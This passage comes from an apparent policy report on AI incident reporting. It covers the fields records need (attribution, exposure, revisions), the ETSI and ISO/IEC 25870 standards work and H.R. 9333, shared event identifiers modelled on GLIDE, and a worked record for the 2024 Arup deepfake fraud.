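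None of the designs includes a question about whether the harm would have happened without AI. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, a proposal to turn the OECD framework into an international standard, leaves proof of cause and effect to the authorities. That is reasonable for a first report, which may come from a victim or a bystander. But the record still needs one field for whether AI was merely present, contributed to the harm or was necessary for it, and another for who made that judgement.

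**Exposure.** Dixon and Frase include "exposed population size", but define it as an estimate of the people who were adversely affected. In disaster accounting, those people are part of the loss. If 50 of a chatbot's 100,000 users came to harm, the field would contain 50, and nobody could calculate a rate from it. The OECD's "breadth of deployment" is also too rough, because it puts all systems used across several sectors or countries in one category, whether they have a million users or a billion. Dixon and Frase usefully ask whether the people affected were users. In the Almendralejo case, this would have shown that the number of app users was the wrong denominator.

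**Revisions.** Dixon and Frase expect some facts to emerge later and recommend an independent agency, modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate significant incidents. But they provide no place for earlier figures, so an update could erase them. If an official toll were revised from 64 to 2,975, for example, the record of the 64 could be lost. Kumar and colleagues keep a frozen version of their data and a log of which candidates they merged, but their process for outside corrections was not yet running when they froze the data in September 2026.

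### Standards work and H.R. 9333

ETSI, a European standards body, published two specifications in March 2026. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a decentralised directory, modelled on a system for software vulnerabilities, through which separate databases can find one another. It also defines an identifier for AI incidents. The record format in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) contains the OECD's 29 criteria and a version number, but no field for that identifier.

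The format also has mistakes that would affect the data. The severity list includes "incident" twice and leaves out "disaster". The list of AI tasks omits "content generation", which is in the OECD's version, so anyone recording a deepfake would have to type in a task. The machine-readable version has syntax errors, so software could not read it as printed. These mistakes are easy to fix, but databases that adopt the format early may each fix them differently.

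The international standard, ISO/IEC 25870, is less advanced. The OECD asked for it in spring 2025, and work began that July. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027. Garris, who edits the draft, aims to keep it compatible with the OECD's framework. The draft still has several stages to go through, and ISO lists the standard as under development.

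The draft covers the contents of a report but not who must report, to whom or when. Two countries could therefore follow the standard and still have very different totals if only one made reporting compulsory. The draft also defines an AI incident as an event that "results or can result in harm", which includes near misses. The OECD would class many of those as AI hazards. Counts under the two definitions could be made to match only if every record stated whether harm had occurred.

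In the United States, Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 18 June 2026. The bill would direct NIST, the national standards agency, to develop a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws. Ross's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* would replace the bill's text but keep the programme voluntary. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, the bill also supports common definitions, technical standards and a national database.

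According to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 9333*, a summary by a bill-tracking site, an "AI flaw" could be a vulnerability, an accident, a case of misuse or another adverse event. Counting these together would be a problem for statistics, because one vulnerability can lead to no accidents or to thousands. NIST could record flaws and harmful events separately and link each event to the flaw behind it. Reporting would be voluntary, so the totals would still depend on which companies took part.

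### One number for each event

Disaster agencies can already show that several records concern the same event. The Asian Disaster Reduction Center in Japan proposed the GLIDE number, which UN agencies, the Red Cross and EM-DAT have used. It consists of a two-letter hazard code, the year, a serial number and a three-letter country code. For the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, Indonesia's number is TS-2004-000147-IDN and Sri Lanka's is TS-2004-000147-LKA. The numbers differ only in the country code, so a compiler can see that both records describe the same tsunami.

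Suppose a cyclone kills 40 people in one country and 25 in its neighbour, and a UN office publishes a regional total of 65. Someone who added up all three reports would get 130 deaths. A shared event number would show that the reports concern the same cyclone. Each report must also state the area it covers, so that the person compiling them knows the 65 already includes the other two figures. They would then count one disaster and 65 deaths. An analyst could use the same method to combine Hurricane Melissa's losses from four countries, which EM-DAT lists in separate rows.

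A GLIDE number includes a hazard code, so a disaster could end up with two numbers if one agency files it as a cyclone and another files it as a flood. The World Meteorological Organization's event catalogue, which its member countries approved in 2019, avoids this by using a random identifier. National weather services record each event's type, time and area separately from the identifier and can correct them without changing it. They can also link events, such as a flood and the cyclone that caused it.

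An arbitrary identifier would suit AI incidents better, because the cause or the responsible company may be unknown at first, as with the Hugging Face break-in. If AIM's entries on that case had shared a number, they could have stayed separate as news stories and still been counted as one event.

Somebody has to assign the numbers, though. In a decentralised system, two databases may give the same case different numbers before their operators notice the duplicate. The operators would then need to choose one number and keep the other as a pointer to it, so that older reports still lead to the right record.

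### A record for the Arup fraud

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call on which all the other participants were fakes that looked and sounded like colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million to five Hong Kong bank accounts. Hong Kong police described the case in February without naming the company, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

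A fuller record might look like this, with an invented event number:

| Field | From public sources | Who could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | AI-2024-000001 | A central register |
| Counting unit | One fraud, 15 transfers | – |
| Date | January 2024 | Arup or its banks: day of each transfer |
| Place of loss | Hong Kong | – |
| Other country involved | United Kingdom (head office) | Police: where the fraudsters were |
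| Cause | Deliberate fraud with fake voices and images | – |
| AI system | Unknown | Police, if they find the fraudsters' equipment |
| Direct loss | HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million at the time | Arup or its banks: exact sum and any money recovered |
| Indirect loss | Unknown | Arup: cost of the investigation and new controls |
| Attribution | AI contributed; probably necessary | Police: full account of the messages and call |
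| Exposure | Unknown | Banks and business surveys: number of similar attempts |
| Revisions | February 2024: company unnamed; May 2024: Arup identified | Police or Arup: later corrections |

The HK$200 million figure looks rounded. If the police rounded to the nearest HK$10 million, the true sum was between HK$195 million and HK$205 million, or roughly US$25 million to US$26 million, which is precise enough for most purposes. The amount recovered could matter far more than the rounding, so the record has to state that the figure is the sum transferred.

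The case also shows how a loss can be counted twice. Hong Kong could record a loss of HK$200 million in its territory, and Britain could record the same loss as about £20 million lost by a British company. A world total would then include around US$51 million, twice the actual loss. The shared number would reveal the overlap, but the two governments would still need a rule for which of them counts the loss. The simplest rule is to count it where the victim made the payment, here Hong Kong, and mark the British entry as related.

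The evidence for attribution is better than in most of the chatbot lawsuits. The employee had doubts about the message and lost them after the call, which suggests that the fakes were necessary for the fraud, though a skilled fraudster might have succeeded with a phone call.

Perhaps no AI company knew that its software was involved. Laws that make developers report would therefore probably miss this case, and the useful reports would come from the victim, its banks and the police.

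When the AI system itself fails, as at Replit, its developer or operator often holds the best evidence. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used. Public databases rarely contain them. Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what belongs in an incident report and what companies should keep for investigators who ask for it. This distinction also helps answer several objections to fuller reporting.

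### Burden, privacy, secrecy and security

Filling in dozens of fields for every incident would take a lot of work. Under Dixon and Frase's proposal, companies would supply every component on the list, including documents that describe the AI system, its model and its training data. Dixon and Frase also warn that reports of general risks could overwhelm a system meant for incidents and near misses. A company could reduce the work by filing its technical documents once per product and referring to them in later reports.

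The fields most useful for statistics are few and mostly simple: date, place, number of people harmed, money lost and the part AI played. Technical details are harder to obtain. In the Agent Incident Registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records did not show whether safety controls had worked. Perset and colleagues argue that reconciling national systems later would take more work than agreeing on a common form now. The conversion table for old UN hazard codes is a small example of that work.

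Privacy is a more serious concern. The date, town and age in a record of a teenager's suicide could identify the family even without a name. A public database could give only the month and the country, and withhold totals for very small groups. But removing details too early makes double counting more likely, because nobody can match a hospital's anonymous report of an injured child with a school's report of the same child. A trusted office, such as a national statistics agency, should match the reports and assign the event number before it removes the details.

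Companies may also want to protect their trade secrets and reputations. In *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) write that telecom operators are often reluctant to disclose AI failures for commercial reasons. For example, an AI spam filter could block legitimate messages without causing a security breach that Indian law requires the operator to report. Agarwal and Nene recommend requiring operators to report high-risk failures, with the data anonymised. Anonymity protects a company's reputation but prevents customers from comparing companies. It might be better to publish the harm under the company's name and let the regulator keep the technical details confidential.

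User numbers are harder to protect, because they are needed to calculate a rate of harm and competitors would like to see them. The regulator could calculate the rate itself and publish only the result. Readers would then have to trust the calculation, so an independent auditor should have access to the original figures.

The OECD and ETSI forms both include a field for the steps to reproduce an incident, which needs the most care for security reasons. Kumar and colleagues publish short quotations and links but no new attack code. A regulator could withhold the steps until the developer had fixed the flaw, and publish the date, type of harm and loss immediately. Those facts would have been little help to anyone planning to copy the Arup fraud.
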